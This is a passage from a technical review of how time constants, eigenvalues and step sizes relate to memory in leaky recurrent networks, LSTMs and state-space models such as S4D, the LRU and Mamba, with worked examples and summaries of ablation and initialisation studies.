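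In the multi-head networks, the relationship between τ and task length reverses, with longer tasks solved using shorter time constants while the units' activity becomes slower. Fixing every τ at 1 did no harm, but fixing it at 2 or 3 sharply reduced the largest N the networks could solve. This is probably because a unit with a larger τ blends neighbouring digits, which both tasks require the network to keep apart.

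A further experiment suggests that the trained τ in these networks reflects the pace of the input rather than how far back the network has to remember. When each digit stayed on for k steps instead of one, with k between 2 and 10, τ settled near k in the multi-head networks. Reading τ as a memory span would therefore give about one digit for a network that remembers 100.

The measured timescales are also a poor guide to memory span. In the multi-head networks, their average levelled off well below 100 steps while N kept rising. To see how this is possible, suppose 30 units with τ = 1 form a chain in which each unit copies the previous unit's last value. The chain holds the last 30 digits but has no slow mode. With random input, each unit's activity is uncorrelated from one step to the next, so its autocorrelation gives a timescale near zero. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues did not show that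 their networks work like this, but some of their results suggest it. In the parity task, the number of dimensions needed to describe 90% of the variation in activity grew almost in proportion to N, as it would if the network spread the digits over more and more units.

### Removing units and disturbing parameters

To test whether units with a long τ matter more, the researchers removed units from the two ends of the ranking, the 20 with the longest τ and the 20 with the shortest. At small N, this changed accuracy by less than 1%. At N = 30, removing slow units harmed the single-head networks much more than removing fast ones. In the multi-head networks, the fast units mattered more. (The paper leaves unclear whether it removed each group at once or one unit at a time, which affects how to read the size of the drop.)

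This is better evidence about timescales than the ablations in language models, because the task fixes how far back the network has to remember. It supports reading τ as a sign of importance in one kind of network and contradicts it in the other, although the two differ only in training history and have the same architecture and tasks. A researcher who had only the finished weights would need a test of this kind to know which reading applies.

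Khajehabdollahi and colleagues also added random noise to the recurrent weights or to the time constants (τ), scaled to a chosen fraction of their overall size. The multi-head networks withstood both kinds of noise better than the single-head networks, with clear differences when the noise was between 10% and 100% in the weights, or between about 2% and 22% in τ. Their tolerance to weight noise is surprising because their memory depends on those weights. A single feedback loop would need precise weights, so the memory probably does not depend on one such loop. The statistical tests pool ten disturbances of each of only four networks per curriculum, so the very small p-values (down to 10^−50) overstate the certainty. The same percentage of noise in τ is also a larger absolute change in the single-head networks, which have longer time constants.

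In single-head networks, the recurrent weights became strongly negative on average as N grew, which seems to keep activity stable when many units are slow. Weakening these negative weights by less than 10% made the activity explode. The long time constants therefore worked only with particular recurrent weights, and even here a unit's τ does not describe a separate memory store.

The tasks are simple, which the researchers list as a limitation. They confirmed the pattern with other nonlinearities. They also trained 500-unit LSTMs and GRUs on parity and found that the multi-head curriculum sped up learning in these networks too. They reported no gate values or biases, so we don't know whether a multi-head LSTM also keeps its forget gates low.

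### When time constants do predict function

A rhythm-switching task gives a more favourable result for τ. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 leaky networks to switch between four rhythms, the slowest at 4–7 cycles per second and the fastest at 30–50. They linearised each network around a fixed point, a state that would stay unchanged without input, and compared its slowest decaying mode with its longest time constant. The mode was slower in 18 of the 20 networks, with a median of 211 milliseconds against 72 for the time constant. The fixed points are unstable, so the networks do not stay there while they produce a rhythm. Still, like the memory results, this result shows that connections can extend timescales beyond those of any unit.

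Yamaguti and Nakamura then held the output of selected units at its average value, which removes their oscillation without changing their mean contribution. Doing this to the fastest 10% of units reduced the power of the two fastest rhythms to almost nothing. Doing it to the slowest 10% left a median of 96% of the power in the fastest rhythm and 79% in the next. Holding any 10% of units constant, whatever their τ, abolished or strongly weakened the slowest rhythm.

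The researchers suggest that a fast rhythm needs units that can respond quickly, and that recurrent connections cannot fully make up for a slow unit. Fast units, however, can together produce slow activity. A short τ is therefore reasonable evidence that a unit can take part in fast processing, but it provides little evidence about whether the unit also takes part in slow processing.

### Memory that grows along a chain of modules

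In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) repeated the parity task with networks that grow. For each new N, they added a module of 5 to 20 leaky units that received the input digits and the activity of the previous module. The new module started as a copy of the previous one, and they trained only the new module's weights. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with similar numbers of parameters on the multi-head curriculum.

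With modules of at least ten units, the modular networks solved one new N in every pass through the data, and one network reached N = 200 before the researchers stopped it. The average trained τ stayed about the same from module to module, while in the ordinary networks it fell to 1. Hamidi and colleagues say both sets of values "seem too small" for the tasks the networks solve. Timescales estimated from autocorrelation increased with N in both kinds of network and were longer in the modular ones.

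The researchers froze parts of the network to find out which connections extended its memory. In networks with five units per module, they trained the recurrent weights once, copied them into every later module and trained only the connections between modules. The network still reached about N = 15. With ten units per module, this restriction made no difference. When they froze the connections between modules and trained the recurrent weights within each module, the small networks failed from N = 3 onwards. Extending the memory therefore depended mainly on how each module used the output of the one before it.

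Hamidi and colleagues conclude that the trained time constants matter little for performance, but in one of their tests the modular networks were more sensitive to noise in τ than the ordinary ones. This may be because each module needs information from the previous one to arrive at the right moment, and changing τ alters that timing. If so, τ can be causally important in a network without measuring how long anything remains in memory. The same noise also affects every module in the chain, so errors can accumulate.

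### Separating unit and network timescales

In their review, Zeraati and colleagues use the results of Khajehabdollahi's team to argue that researchers need to separate the contributions of cellular time constants and network connections to computation. They also cite evidence that the timescales of spontaneous activity and task responses are uncorrelated across single neurons, so describing even one neuron may require more than one timescale.

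The wider evidence on trained time constants is mixed. The review cites several studies in which networks with varied, trainable time constants performed better, and some in which the learned values recovered the timescales of the process that generated the data. However, most of the studies did not test whether recurrent connections could have produced the same results. In an artificial network, an experimenter can separate the effects of a unit's time constant from those of its recurrent connections by cutting the connections, driving the unit with the same input and measuring its autocorrelation again.

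### Which gated and state-space models have this feedback

The same difficulty applies to an LSTM, because each unit's output feeds into the gates and new content of every unit in the layer at the next step. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) analyses such networks with random weights. High forget-gate values can produce many slow modes, but the input and output gates control the size of the largest eigenvalue. The forget-gate biases therefore influence the layer's timescales but do not determine them alone.

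A diagonal state-space layer has no such loop, because its channels evolve independently. *On Memory* (2025) proves this for Mamba using the fact that a product of diagonal matrices is diagonal, even when the step sizes vary. The step sizes do not create feedback, since they depend on the layer's current input, not its previous state. Within one layer, the retention factors therefore describe exactly how fast old content fades.

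Some newer designs bring the mixing back. Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026), in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, let channels within small groups feed into one another at every step. The pair of units above is one such group. With groups of five, their model could track a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a task on which Mamba-2 reached only 26% accuracy. This mixing makes the timescales harder to interpret, because they no longer appear in individual gate values and have to be calculated from the eigenvalues of each group. An upper limit on the timescales is still easy to read from the gates, because the model scales the gates in each row so that their absolute values add up to 1. No eigenvalue of a group can then exceed 1 minus the group's smallest input gate. If that gate is 0.05, the largest possible retention is 0.95,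 which corresponds to a timescale of 19.5 steps.

Stacking layers can lengthen memory even in purely diagonal models. Suppose a channel with a retention factor of 0.9 feeds a channel with the same factor in the next layer. After k steps, the trace of a single input in the second channel is proportional to (k + 1) · 0.9^k. This trace grows for about nine steps and takes about 29 steps from the input to fall to 1/e of its peak, although each channel alone has a timescale of 9.5 steps. The trace eventually shrinks by almost 10% per step, so stacking delays the decay without slowing its final rate. A feedback loop can slow that rate.

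Real models also have nonlinear operations and input-dependent gates between the layers. A lower layer that retains information about an earlier word can influence the step size in a higher layer, and so determine whether a channel there keeps its content. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) describes how the representations of different tokens become too similar as Mamba models get deeper. In its tests of recalling values paired with earlier keys, adding layers improved recall when one channel had its retention fixed at zero, so that it represented only the current token. This channel helped the model recall earlier content even though its own timescale was the shortest possible.

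## Eigenvalues and step sizes in S4-type state-space models

In a diagonal state-space layer, the channels do not feed into one another. Older models of this family, such as S4, its diagonal version S4D and the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), also multiply each mode by the same number at every step, whatever the input, so a mode's timescale is the same on every sequence. This makes them the best case for computing timescales from weights alone. If such a timescale still fails to describe the model's memory, gates and feedback cannot be the reason.

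### What the eigenvalues and Δ determine

S4 and S4D run a separate small state-space model on each feature of a layer's input. The state of each model is called a channel and typically holds 32 complex numbers, called modes. All modes in a channel share one step size Δ, so doubling Δ halves all their timescales. As *How to Train Your HiPPO* points out, only the products of Δ with the other parameters enter the computation. Doubling Δ while halving A and B therefore leaves the model unchanged, so neither Δ nor an eigenvalue A_n is a timescale by itself.

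In S4D every A_n starts with a real part of −1/2, so all modes in a channel have the same initial timescale, 2/Δ, and differ only in how fast they oscillate. In S4D-Lin, the n-th imaginary part is πn, so the n-th mode completes exactly n oscillations per timescale for any Δ. Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues criticise this coupling in *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025), because lowering Δ to lengthen a channel's memory also slows its oscillations. They also show that modes become indistinguishable when Δ is too large. At Δ = 0.1, every S4D-Lin mode above the tenth has a period of less than two steps, so on a discrete sequence it looks like a slower oscillation.

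Other designs loosen the coupling. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) reports better performance with a separate Δ for every mode. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) builds the LRU from an ordinary recurrent network. The LRU has no Δ and learns each eigenvalue's magnitude and phase (angle) as separate parameters.

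The formula T = −1/(Δ · Re A_n) also assumes the exponential conversion from continuous time to steps. The sample code for S4D uses the bilinear conversion, λ = (1 + ΔA/2)/(1 − ΔA/2), where λ is the eigenvalue per step. For a mode with real part −1/2 and imaginary part ω, working out |λ| gives

T ≈ (2/Δ) · (1 + (Δω/2)²)

The bilinear rule's timescale matches the usual formula for slow oscillations but not for fast ones. With Δ = 0.1, the fastest of 32 S4D-Lin modes has a timescale of about 494 steps under the bilinear rule and 20 under the exponential rule. Yet Gu and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance between the two rules when they tested S4D-Inv, a variant whose fastest modes oscillate even faster. Either training compensates for the difference or these modes contribute little to the output, so we can't infer what the model does from their initial timescales.

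### Starting values and the reasons for them

*Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced S4 in response to tasks that earlier models could not solve. The paper cited the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks on long sequences. On the hardest, Path-X, which presents an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels, no existing model did better than guessing.

The S4 paper drew Δ from a log-uniform distribution between 0.001 and 0.1 without explaining the range. *How to Train Your HiPPO*, which shares an author with it, later gave a reason. It describes S4's state as a compressed record of the past in which the importance of an input t steps back falls as e^(−Δt). The average distance under this weighting is 1/Δ steps, so the range covers dependencies of 10 to 1,000 steps. (The timescale of an S4D mode, 2/Δ, is twice as long because the importance corresponds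 to the square of the mode's decay.) For Path-X, the researchers lowered the range to between 0.0001 and 0.01 to suit the length of the task's sequences.

Because the distribution is log-uniform, half of the S4D channels start with timescales below 200 steps and half between 200 and 2,000. Chrono initialisation would put most of them near the top of the range.

A memorisation test shows how much these starting values matter. One layer of a variant called S4-FouT had to output its input with a delay of 1,000 steps. At initialisation, its memory covers exactly the last 2/Δ steps, so the right Δ is 0.002. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, and guessing gives about 0.43.

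| Initial Δ | Initial reach (steps) | Error, A and B frozen | Error, A and B trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
| 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 0.004 | 500 | 0.423 | 0.126 |
| 0.008 | 250 | 0.433 | 0.293 |

Training extended a memory that was too short. At Δ = 0.004, the frozen model's memory did not reach back to the input it had to reproduce, and training cut the error by 70%. But the error was still 16 times that of the model with the right starting value. Training hardly helped when the initial memory was too long. All five models had the same task, so the starting value would have made no difference to the final error if training had found the timescales the task required.

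Orvieto and colleagues first gave the LRU the eigenvalues of a large random matrix with standard (Glorot) initialisation, which spread evenly over the disc of complex numbers with magnitude below 1. The median timescale on this disc is 2.9 steps, and 2% of the modes have a retention above 0.99. (*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) shows that the random matrix itself becomes unstable over long sequences.) Orvieto and colleagues then confined the eigenvalues to a ring between two radii, r_min and r_max, with both close to 1 for long-range tasks. Their reason, shared by every method of this kind, was that powers of a small number vanish quickly. A ring from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, has a median timescale of 18 steps and a maximum of 99.5.

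Tuning the ring improved accuracy less than this reasoning might suggest. It raised accuracy from 93.5% to 94.4% on Pathfinder, a 1,024-step version of Path-X, and from 87.2% to 88.1% on an image task. A parameterisation that keeps every eigenvalue's magnitude below 1 during training had already raised Pathfinder accuracy from 65.4% to 93.5%. A network that started with mostly very fast modes could therefore solve a 1,024-step task, either because training slowed some modes down or because a few slow ones were enough.

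On Path-X, the phases mattered as much as the magnitudes. With phases spread over the full circle, the model fitted some of the training data but stayed at chance on the test data, whereas restricting the phases to between 0 and π/10 raised test accuracy to 94.2%. Orvieto and colleagues explain that slow modes with large phases store averages of local oscillations in the input, while those with small phases store more global patterns. Both kinds retain input for equally long, so their timescales don't show whether a network solves the task.

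Gu and colleagues' tests of S4D support the same conclusion. Drawing each real part at random between −1 and 0, which scatters the timescales, lowered S4D-Lin's score by less than one percentage point on both an image task and a speech task. Multiplying all imaginary parts by 0.01 or 100, which leaves the decay rates unchanged under the exponential rule, lowered its score by seven to eight points on images and two to four on speech. S4D-Inv's speech score fell by 52 points when its imaginary parts were multiplied by 100.

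### From modes to the kernel

The output of a channel combines its modes. If w_n is the weight with which mode n reaches the output (the product of its input weight B_n and its read-out weight C_n), an input k steps back affects the output by

K_k = Σ w_n · λ_n^k

This function of the lag k is the channel's kernel. For complex modes, the model takes the real part. *Decision S4* (2023), which applies S4 to reinforcement learning, plots the range of each mode in a trained model but cautions that the plot ignores the read-out, which the output depends on. Two small examples with real modes show why the read-out matters.

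Suppose a channel has a fast mode with retention 0.5 and weight 1, and a slow mode with retention 0.99 and weight 0.01. How much the slow mode matters depends on the input and the lag.

| Quantity | Fast mode | Slow mode | Slow mode's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel at lag 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Kernel at lag 20 | 0.000001 | 0.0082 | more than 99.9% |
| Response to a constant input of 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
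| Output variance under white noise | 1.333 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

For a constant input, the contributions at all lags add up, and the slow mode contributes 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 of the total of 3. For white noise, where each input is independent of the others, the squares add up instead, and the slow mode alone contributes only 0.01²/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.005 to the output variance. The total variance is 1.378, including 0.040 from the overlap between the two modes, so removing the slow mode would lower it by about 3%. This channel therefore has a real memory of 100 steps if its input changes slowly, but almost none if its input is noise.

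The slow mode would dominate a plot of the recorded state, even though it supplies only 0.4% of the output's variance. Orvieto and colleagues show that under white noise a mode with input weight 1 has a variance of 1/(1 − |λ|²), which is 50 for the slow mode and 1.3 for the fast one. In the LRU, this growth in variance as |λ| approaches 1 made training on Path-X fail, so the model scales each mode's input, initially by √(1 − |λ|²). Comparisons of read-out weights between modes have to account for this scaling.

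Now take two slow modes with retentions 0.99 and 0.98 and weights +1 and −1:

K_k = 0.99^k − 0.98^k

The two modes have timescales of 99.5 and 49.5 steps, and each on its own responds most strongly to the newest input. Their contributions cancel at lag 0, so together they do not respond to that input at all. The kernel rises to a peak of 0.25 near lag 69 and then declines, so the channel responds most strongly to inputs from about 69 steps earlier, which neither timescale would suggest. Switching off the 0.98 mode would raise the response at lag 0 from zero to 1, four times the original peak. That mode suppresses recent input only in combination with the other mode, although an experimenter might conclude from this result that suppression is its own function.

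Modes normally cancel one another in S4D. All modes in a channel start with the same decay, so the kernel's shape has to come from how their oscillations add up. With Δ = 0.01, every S4D-Lin mode has a timescale of 200 steps, but a kernel of 32 equally weighted modes drops from 32 at lag 0 to about 2 at lag 3 because the oscillations quickly move out of phase. They are back in phase at lag 200, where the kernel briefly returns to 37% of its starting value. Other weights on the same modes would produce a smooth average over hundreds of steps.

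The original S4 shows that comparing models by their eigenvalues can mislead in both directions. Its state matrix has eigenvalues −1, −2, −3 and so on, while the eigenvalues of its diagonal approximation all have real part −1/2. Yet Gu and colleagues proved that the two produce the same set of kernels as the state grows, apart from a factor of two in the input weights. They also tested a diagonal model with exactly S4's eigenvalues, which scored 5.5 points below S4D-Inv on images and 10.2 points below it on speech, although in exact arithmetic it can compute everything that S4 can. In *Autocorrelation Matters*, Liu and Li (2025) explain that models with real eigenvalues like these train badly because their decaying curves are so similar. This makes finding the right weights for the curves a badly conditioned problem, and the conditioning gets exponentially worse with the number of modes.

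Even a kernel has to be interpreted in terms of the task. Solozabal and colleagues plotted the kernels that S4D learned on 32×32-pixel images read row by row. These kernels respond to pixels near the current one in the image. The pixel three rows up is 96 steps back in the sequence, so a channel needs a timescale of around 100 steps even for a local operation such as detecting a vertical edge.

### Transitions that are not diagonalisable

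In the second example, the closer the two retentions are, the larger the opposing weights must be to keep the kernel the same size. As both retentions approach λ, the kernel approaches k · λ^(k−1). No diagonal system produces this limit exactly, but a matrix with a Jordan block does. A Jordan block is a group of modes that share one eigenvalue and feed into one another in a chain.

*The Illusion of State* (Dadwal, 2026) proves that a linear state-space model's memory of an input after k steps follows k^(m−1) · ρ^k, up to constant factors. Here ρ is the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue magnitude, and m is the size of the largest Jordan block with that magnitude. With ρ = 0.99 and m = 1, an input's trace falls to 1/e after 99.5 steps. With the same ρ and m = 2, the trace grows until about step 100 and falls to 1/e of its peak at step 313. Stacked diagonal layers, as described earlier,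 produce a curve of the same form.

*State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) shows that such models forget exponentially in the long run. The factor k^(m−1) is consistent with this because it grows too slowly to prevent exponential forgetting, but it can delay the decline beyond the length of the sequences on which people use the model.

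In Dadwal's experiments, Jordan blocks had two effects that the spectral radius does not capture. Matrices with Jordan blocks were much better at associative recall, in which the model has to return the value it saw with a given key. They were worse at counting tasks in formal languages, which need several independent states.

For S4D and the LRU, the result leaves each mode's timescale intact, because a diagonal matrix always has m = 1. But it limits what we can infer about a whole layer or network from the slowest eigenvalue. In a model with a full matrix, training is unlikely to produce an exact Jordan block, because almost every matrix is diagonalisable. However, a matrix that is close to having such a block behaves in much the same way for a long time, and we could not detect this from its eigenvalues alone.

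### The right Δ depends on the input

If the best timescale depended only on how far back the useful information lies, a trained or well-chosen Δ would measure that distance. Liu and Li show that it also depends on how the inputs correlate with one another. For a channel with m modes that reads L inputs, they bound the average squared output at initialisation by

Δ² · m² · L · λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the input's autocorrelation matrix, the table of average products of the inputs at every pair of positions. With inputs of variance 1, it ranges from 1 for uncorrelated inputs to L for a constant input. To keep the bound fixed as sequences grow, Δ should shrink as 1/√L for uncorrelated inputs and as 1/L for a constant one. Taking these rules literally at L = 1,024, with real parts of −1/2, gives timescales of 64 and 2,048 steps. The task does not appear in the calculation.

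The bound concerns the size of the output before training, and it matters less for modes that decay. When Liu and Li set the real parts of the eigenvalues to −1/2, the output stayed stable under all the scalings they tried. With real parts of zero, the scaling mattered, and sequences of image pixels, which are strongly correlated, needed a scaling of 1/L. When they trained a model to copy uncorrelated data, the usual range of initial step sizes, from 1/L to 0.1, always did worse than a range with a lower limit of 1/√L. The better range had shorter timescales, even though copying requires exact memory of distant inputs.

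A small Δ in a model of images may therefore reflect smooth input rather than a need for long memory. Training the same model after removing the correlations between inputs could distinguish the two. Liu and Li removed these correlations from handwritten digits, but they used the data to study the real parts of the eigenvalues.

A mode never decays if its eigenvalue has a real part of zero. In one experiment, models had to add the first and last of 128 inputs. A model whose real parts started at zero learned the required kernel, which has a spike at each end, while one whose real parts started at −1/2 missed the distant spike. In a second experiment, S4D models were trained on the Long Range Arena with the real parts initially set to zero in a randomly chosen 10% of channels, and without forcing the modes to decay. Average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1%, and accuracy on Path-X rose from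 92.0% to 97.6%.

After training, between 1.3% and 4.3% of all real parts were zero or positive, depending on the task. Most of the modes that started without decay had therefore acquired some, so training does move eigenvalues. For the rest, the timescale formula gives infinity or a negative number. These values make little difference in practice. Over 1,024 steps, a mode with a timescale of 100,000 keeps 99% of its content, and a mode with an infinite timescale keeps 100%. Once a timescale is much longer than the training sequences, its exact value has little effect on the output, so training does little to constrain it.

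### Kernels trained on source code

Ravikumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) examined learned kernels directly in *Analysis of Long Range Dependency Understanding in State Space Models*. They trained single-layer models to detect security flaws in 22,734 functions from the Debian Linux kernel and Chromium, cutting each function off at 256 tokens. Four of the models gave the same S4D layer different input, which was either the embedded tokens, the output of one of two kinds of convolution, or the output of a "state memory replay" block, which multiplies the output of a convolution by the original embeddings. After training, they computed the frequency at which each kernel was strongest.

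| Input to the S4D layer | Strongest period (tokens) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 5–6 | 87.02 |
| Depthwise convolution | 12 | 87.17 |
| Ordinary convolution | 7 | 86.22 |
| State memory replay | 50 | 88.03 |

They conclude that S4D alone learns only short-range dependencies and that the replay block improves performance by letting it learn long-range ones. If so, a mode's learned role depends on what earlier layers pass to it, and we can infer little about that role from its eigenvalue alone.

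However, a kernel's period is a poor measure of its range. The kernel 0.99^k · cos(2πk/5.5) has a strongest period of 5.5 tokens but a timescale of 99.5 tokens, so it responds to rapid changes in the input, including those from 100 tokens ago. The study mostly measures the eigenvalues' phases, and a claim about range would also require measuring how the kernels decay.

The link to performance is also weak. An ordinary convolution without S4D scored 87.66, above three of the four models in the table. The replay model beats plain S4D by 1.2 points of accuracy, about 27 of the 2,273 test functions, and Ravikumar and colleagues do not report the variation between training runs. Only one function in ten has a flaw, so a program that always answered "no flaw" would be right 90% of the time, more often than any of their models.

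They analysed the kernels only after training, so the differences could partly come from the starting values. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of training from those of the starting values, because it follows the kernels through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the kernels towards short-range dependencies, but the eigenvalues may not have moved, since new read-out weights on the same modes can also turn a long kernel into a short one, as in the S4D-Lin example above. The paper also notes that its thresholds for classifying kernels by frequency need refinement.

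### Models whose eigenvalues stay untrained

Freezing the eigenvalues directly tests whether a model needs to learn them, and Gu and colleagues froze both A and B in their S4D ablations. With S4D-Lin, image accuracy was 85.0% with frozen matrices and 85.8% with trained ones. Freezing slightly lowered the error in predicting blood oxygen from other vital signs, but it cut speech accuracy from 89.6% to 75.6%. The speech sequences have 16,000 steps, eight times the longest initial timescale, and Gu and colleagues suspect that training A and B made up for a poor choice of Δ.

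Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, give a theoretical reason why initial eigenvalues matter so much. They measure how well the best linear read-out could reconstruct the input from τ steps ago, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the inputs are random and independent. For a single real mode this memory function is

M(τ) = (1 − λ²) · λ^(2τ)

With λ = 0.5, the mode preserves 75% of the variance of the newest input and 19% of the one before. With λ = 0.99, it preserves only 2% of the newest and 0.7% of the input from 50 steps ago. In both cases, the fractions add up to 1 over all lags. In general the total cannot exceed the number of modes, so longer memory has to be less accurate. A channel with 32 modes, for example, cannot retain 1,000 independent inputs well, however slowly the modes decay.

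Guan and colleagues then show that the gradient for the read-out weights depends on the target only through this function. If the answer depends on inputs at lags where M is close to zero, the gradient gives training almost no information about it. They conclude that a model should start with the longest possible memory, even if that memory is weak. The derivation assumes random input and fixed eigenvalues, so it does not rule out extending the memory by training the eigenvalues, as happened in the delay task.

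S4D was trained on the Long Range Arena six times with trainable eigenvalues and six times with eigenvalues fixed at their initial values. The table gives the best run in each case. "Linear" stands for evenly spaced real eigenvalues, one of three simple alternatives to the S4D values.

| Task | S4D-Inv, trained | S4D-Inv, fixed | Linear, trained | Linear, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 53.0% |
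| Text | 85.3% | 85.7% | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| Retrieval | 86.3% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Image | 86.4% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 68.6% |
| Pathfinder | 91.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Path-X | 92.2% | 93.2% | 82.0% | 66.9% |

With S4D-Inv, fixed eigenvalues did better than trained ones on four of the six tasks, partly because the trained baseline was weak. Gu and colleagues had published higher accuracies than this baseline on every task, also using S4D-Inv with trained eigenvalues, including 91.1% on Retrieval. The fixed models beat those published figures only on Path-X (93.2% against 92.8%). It is safer to conclude that training the eigenvalues brings little benefit when they start from good values.

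Training improved the simple alternatives by almost 10 points on Image and 15 on Path-X in the linear case, but they did not catch up on either task. Guan and colleagues compared memory functions on Pathfinder and found that the trained alternatives still had shorter memories than S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin had before training. The weights of the linear layer after each state-space layer changed a great deal, even when the eigenvalues could change too.

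The training procedure also keeps eigenvalues near their initial values. Orvieto and colleagues use a smaller learning rate for the recurrent parameters than for the rest of the network, following earlier work on S4. Guan and colleagues write that training can only slightly adjust eigenvalues with magnitudes close to 1, because a magnitude above 1 makes the output explode. If a trained S4D channel has a timescale of 1,000 steps, the most likely explanation is that its timescale was about that long at initialization.

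A mode with an untrained eigenvalue can still have a learned function. The fixed models solved Path-X with the modes they were given, so they must have learned which modes to use and how to combine them. They learned this in the read-out weights and the surrounding layers, so a list of timescales does not show it. Comparing eigenvalues before and after training would identify the modes that moved, and the learned kernels would show which modes affect the output.

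Switching modes off would test this more directly. Solozabal and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed a large share of the modes from such models with minimal effect on performance. Many modes in a trained model therefore have an exact timescale but either do almost nothing or do something the remaining modes can take over.

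## Sorting Mamba channels into local and global by their decay

Unlike S4D, Mamba computes the step size Δ from each token, so a channel's retention factor varies from token to token, and the fraction of its state that it keeps over a passage is the product of the factors at each token. *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measures this product on typical text and sorts channels by it to decide which ones to edit when a model reads inputs longer than those it was trained on.

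### One channel at two step sizes

A channel here is the block of state that belongs to one feature, usually 16 numbers, or entries, which share Δ. With the default starting values, A runs from −1 to −16 across them. Over a passage of k tokens, an entry keeps

exp(A · (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k))

of what it held at the beginning. Suppose that Δ is 0.01 on ordinary tokens and 5 on one particular token.

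| A | Timescale at Δ = 0.01 (tokens) | Left after 100 ordinary tokens | Left after one token with Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| −4 | 25 | 1.8% | 0.0000002% |
| −16 | 6.25 | 0.00001% | practically nothing |

With the same weights, the slowest entry has a timescale of 100 tokens on one stretch of text and is erased within a single token on another. If the bias alone gives Δ = 0.01, the input has to add about 9.6 to the sum inside the softplus to raise Δ to 5. Adding 2.35 raises Δ to 0.1, which shortens every timescale in the channel tenfold.

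In the usual implementation, Δ also scales the new content, which is Δ_t · B_t · x_t, so a token with Δ = 0.01 enters with 1/500 of the weight of a token with Δ = 5. If 100 tokens with Δ = 0.01 follow one with Δ = 5, and B_t · x_t is always 1, the slowest entry ends up holding 1.84 from the first token and 0.63 from the other hundred combined. If Δ were 0.01 throughout, all the tokens would enter with the same weight.

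At Δ = 0, the retention is exactly 1 and the channel takes in no new input. *Sessa* (2026) describes this as freezing time, and shows that a Mamba channel forgets exponentially with distance if it cannot keep Δ near zero over a long interval. Some trained models apparently can keep it there. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on 256-token sequences to recall which token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and the model still did so perfectly at 1,048,576 tokens. To retain even 37% of its state over that distance, an entry with A = −1 needs an average Δ of about one millionth, a thousandth of the smallest default starting value.

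The step sizes also depend on how often the input repeats. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that, on repeating patterns, the average Δ in a model's early layers was smaller when the period was longer. A timescale measured on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

### A threshold on cumulative decay

Ye and colleagues defined a channel's receptive field as the range over which the weight connecting an earlier token j to the output at token i exceeds 0.001. This weight is the product of how strongly the channel takes in token j, the retention factors between j and i, and how strongly the output reads the state at i. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, trained on sequences of 2,000 tokens, most channels had short receptive fields, while others covered the whole sequence. They called the short-range channels local and the others global.

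Their sorting rule uses only the retention factors. They multiply the factors over a sequence of the training length, average the result over the channel's entries, and label the channel global if the average exceeds a threshold θ. In the terms used for LSTMs, this is a gate-measured timescale. A channel that holds its content long enough counts as global even if the output rarely reads it.

For each model, Ye and colleagues tried eleven thresholds and kept the one with the best average accuracy on LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks with long inputs. The chosen thresholds differ greatly between models. The fourth column below converts each into the shortest average timescale a global channel can have.

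| Model | Training length (tokens) | θ | Shortest "global" timescale (tokens) | LongBench-E, original | LongBench-E, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 | 10^−30 | about 30 | 8.37% | 17.33% |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 | 0.05 | about 670 | 8.21% | 17.34% |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 4,000 | 0.00001 | about 350 | 11.43% | 17.82% |

(Mamba-2 is a later version in which all entries of a channel share one value of A. Zamba2 combines such layers with attention.)

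In Mamba-1.4B, a channel with a timescale of 30 tokens can count as global, although almost nothing in it would survive the 2,000 tokens of a training sequence. This is hard to reconcile with the definition by receptive field. The channel in the worked example, with Δ at 0.01 throughout, has an average cumulative retention of about 10^−10. It is global by the first threshold and local by the other two. A single token with Δ = 5 in the middle of the sequence would erase nearly all of what the channel had stored from earlier tokens, but it would not change any of these labels. If such a token occurred every 100 tokens, the channel would be local by all three thresholds.

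### Longer inputs and the token filter

A channel that keeps 5% of its content over 2,000 tokens keeps 0.05^8 of it over 16,000, or about 4 parts in 100 billion. Ye and colleagues found that the receptive fields of global channels did not grow to cover the longer input, and they blame this decay for Mamba's poor results on long documents.

Their remedy needs no retraining. In the global channels, they skip every token whose Δ falls below a cutoff, setting its retention to 1 and its new content to 0. The cutoff rises with the length of the input, so that the total decay stays about the same as over a training sequence. For a 16,000-token input and a training length of 2,000, the Δ values of the remaining tokens must add up to an eighth of the original total. Since these tokens have the largest Δ, there can be at most 2,000 of them, so the channel in effect processes a shortened document. Ye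 and colleagues computed the cutoffs in advance from five sequences of the Pile, the dataset on which Mamba was trained.

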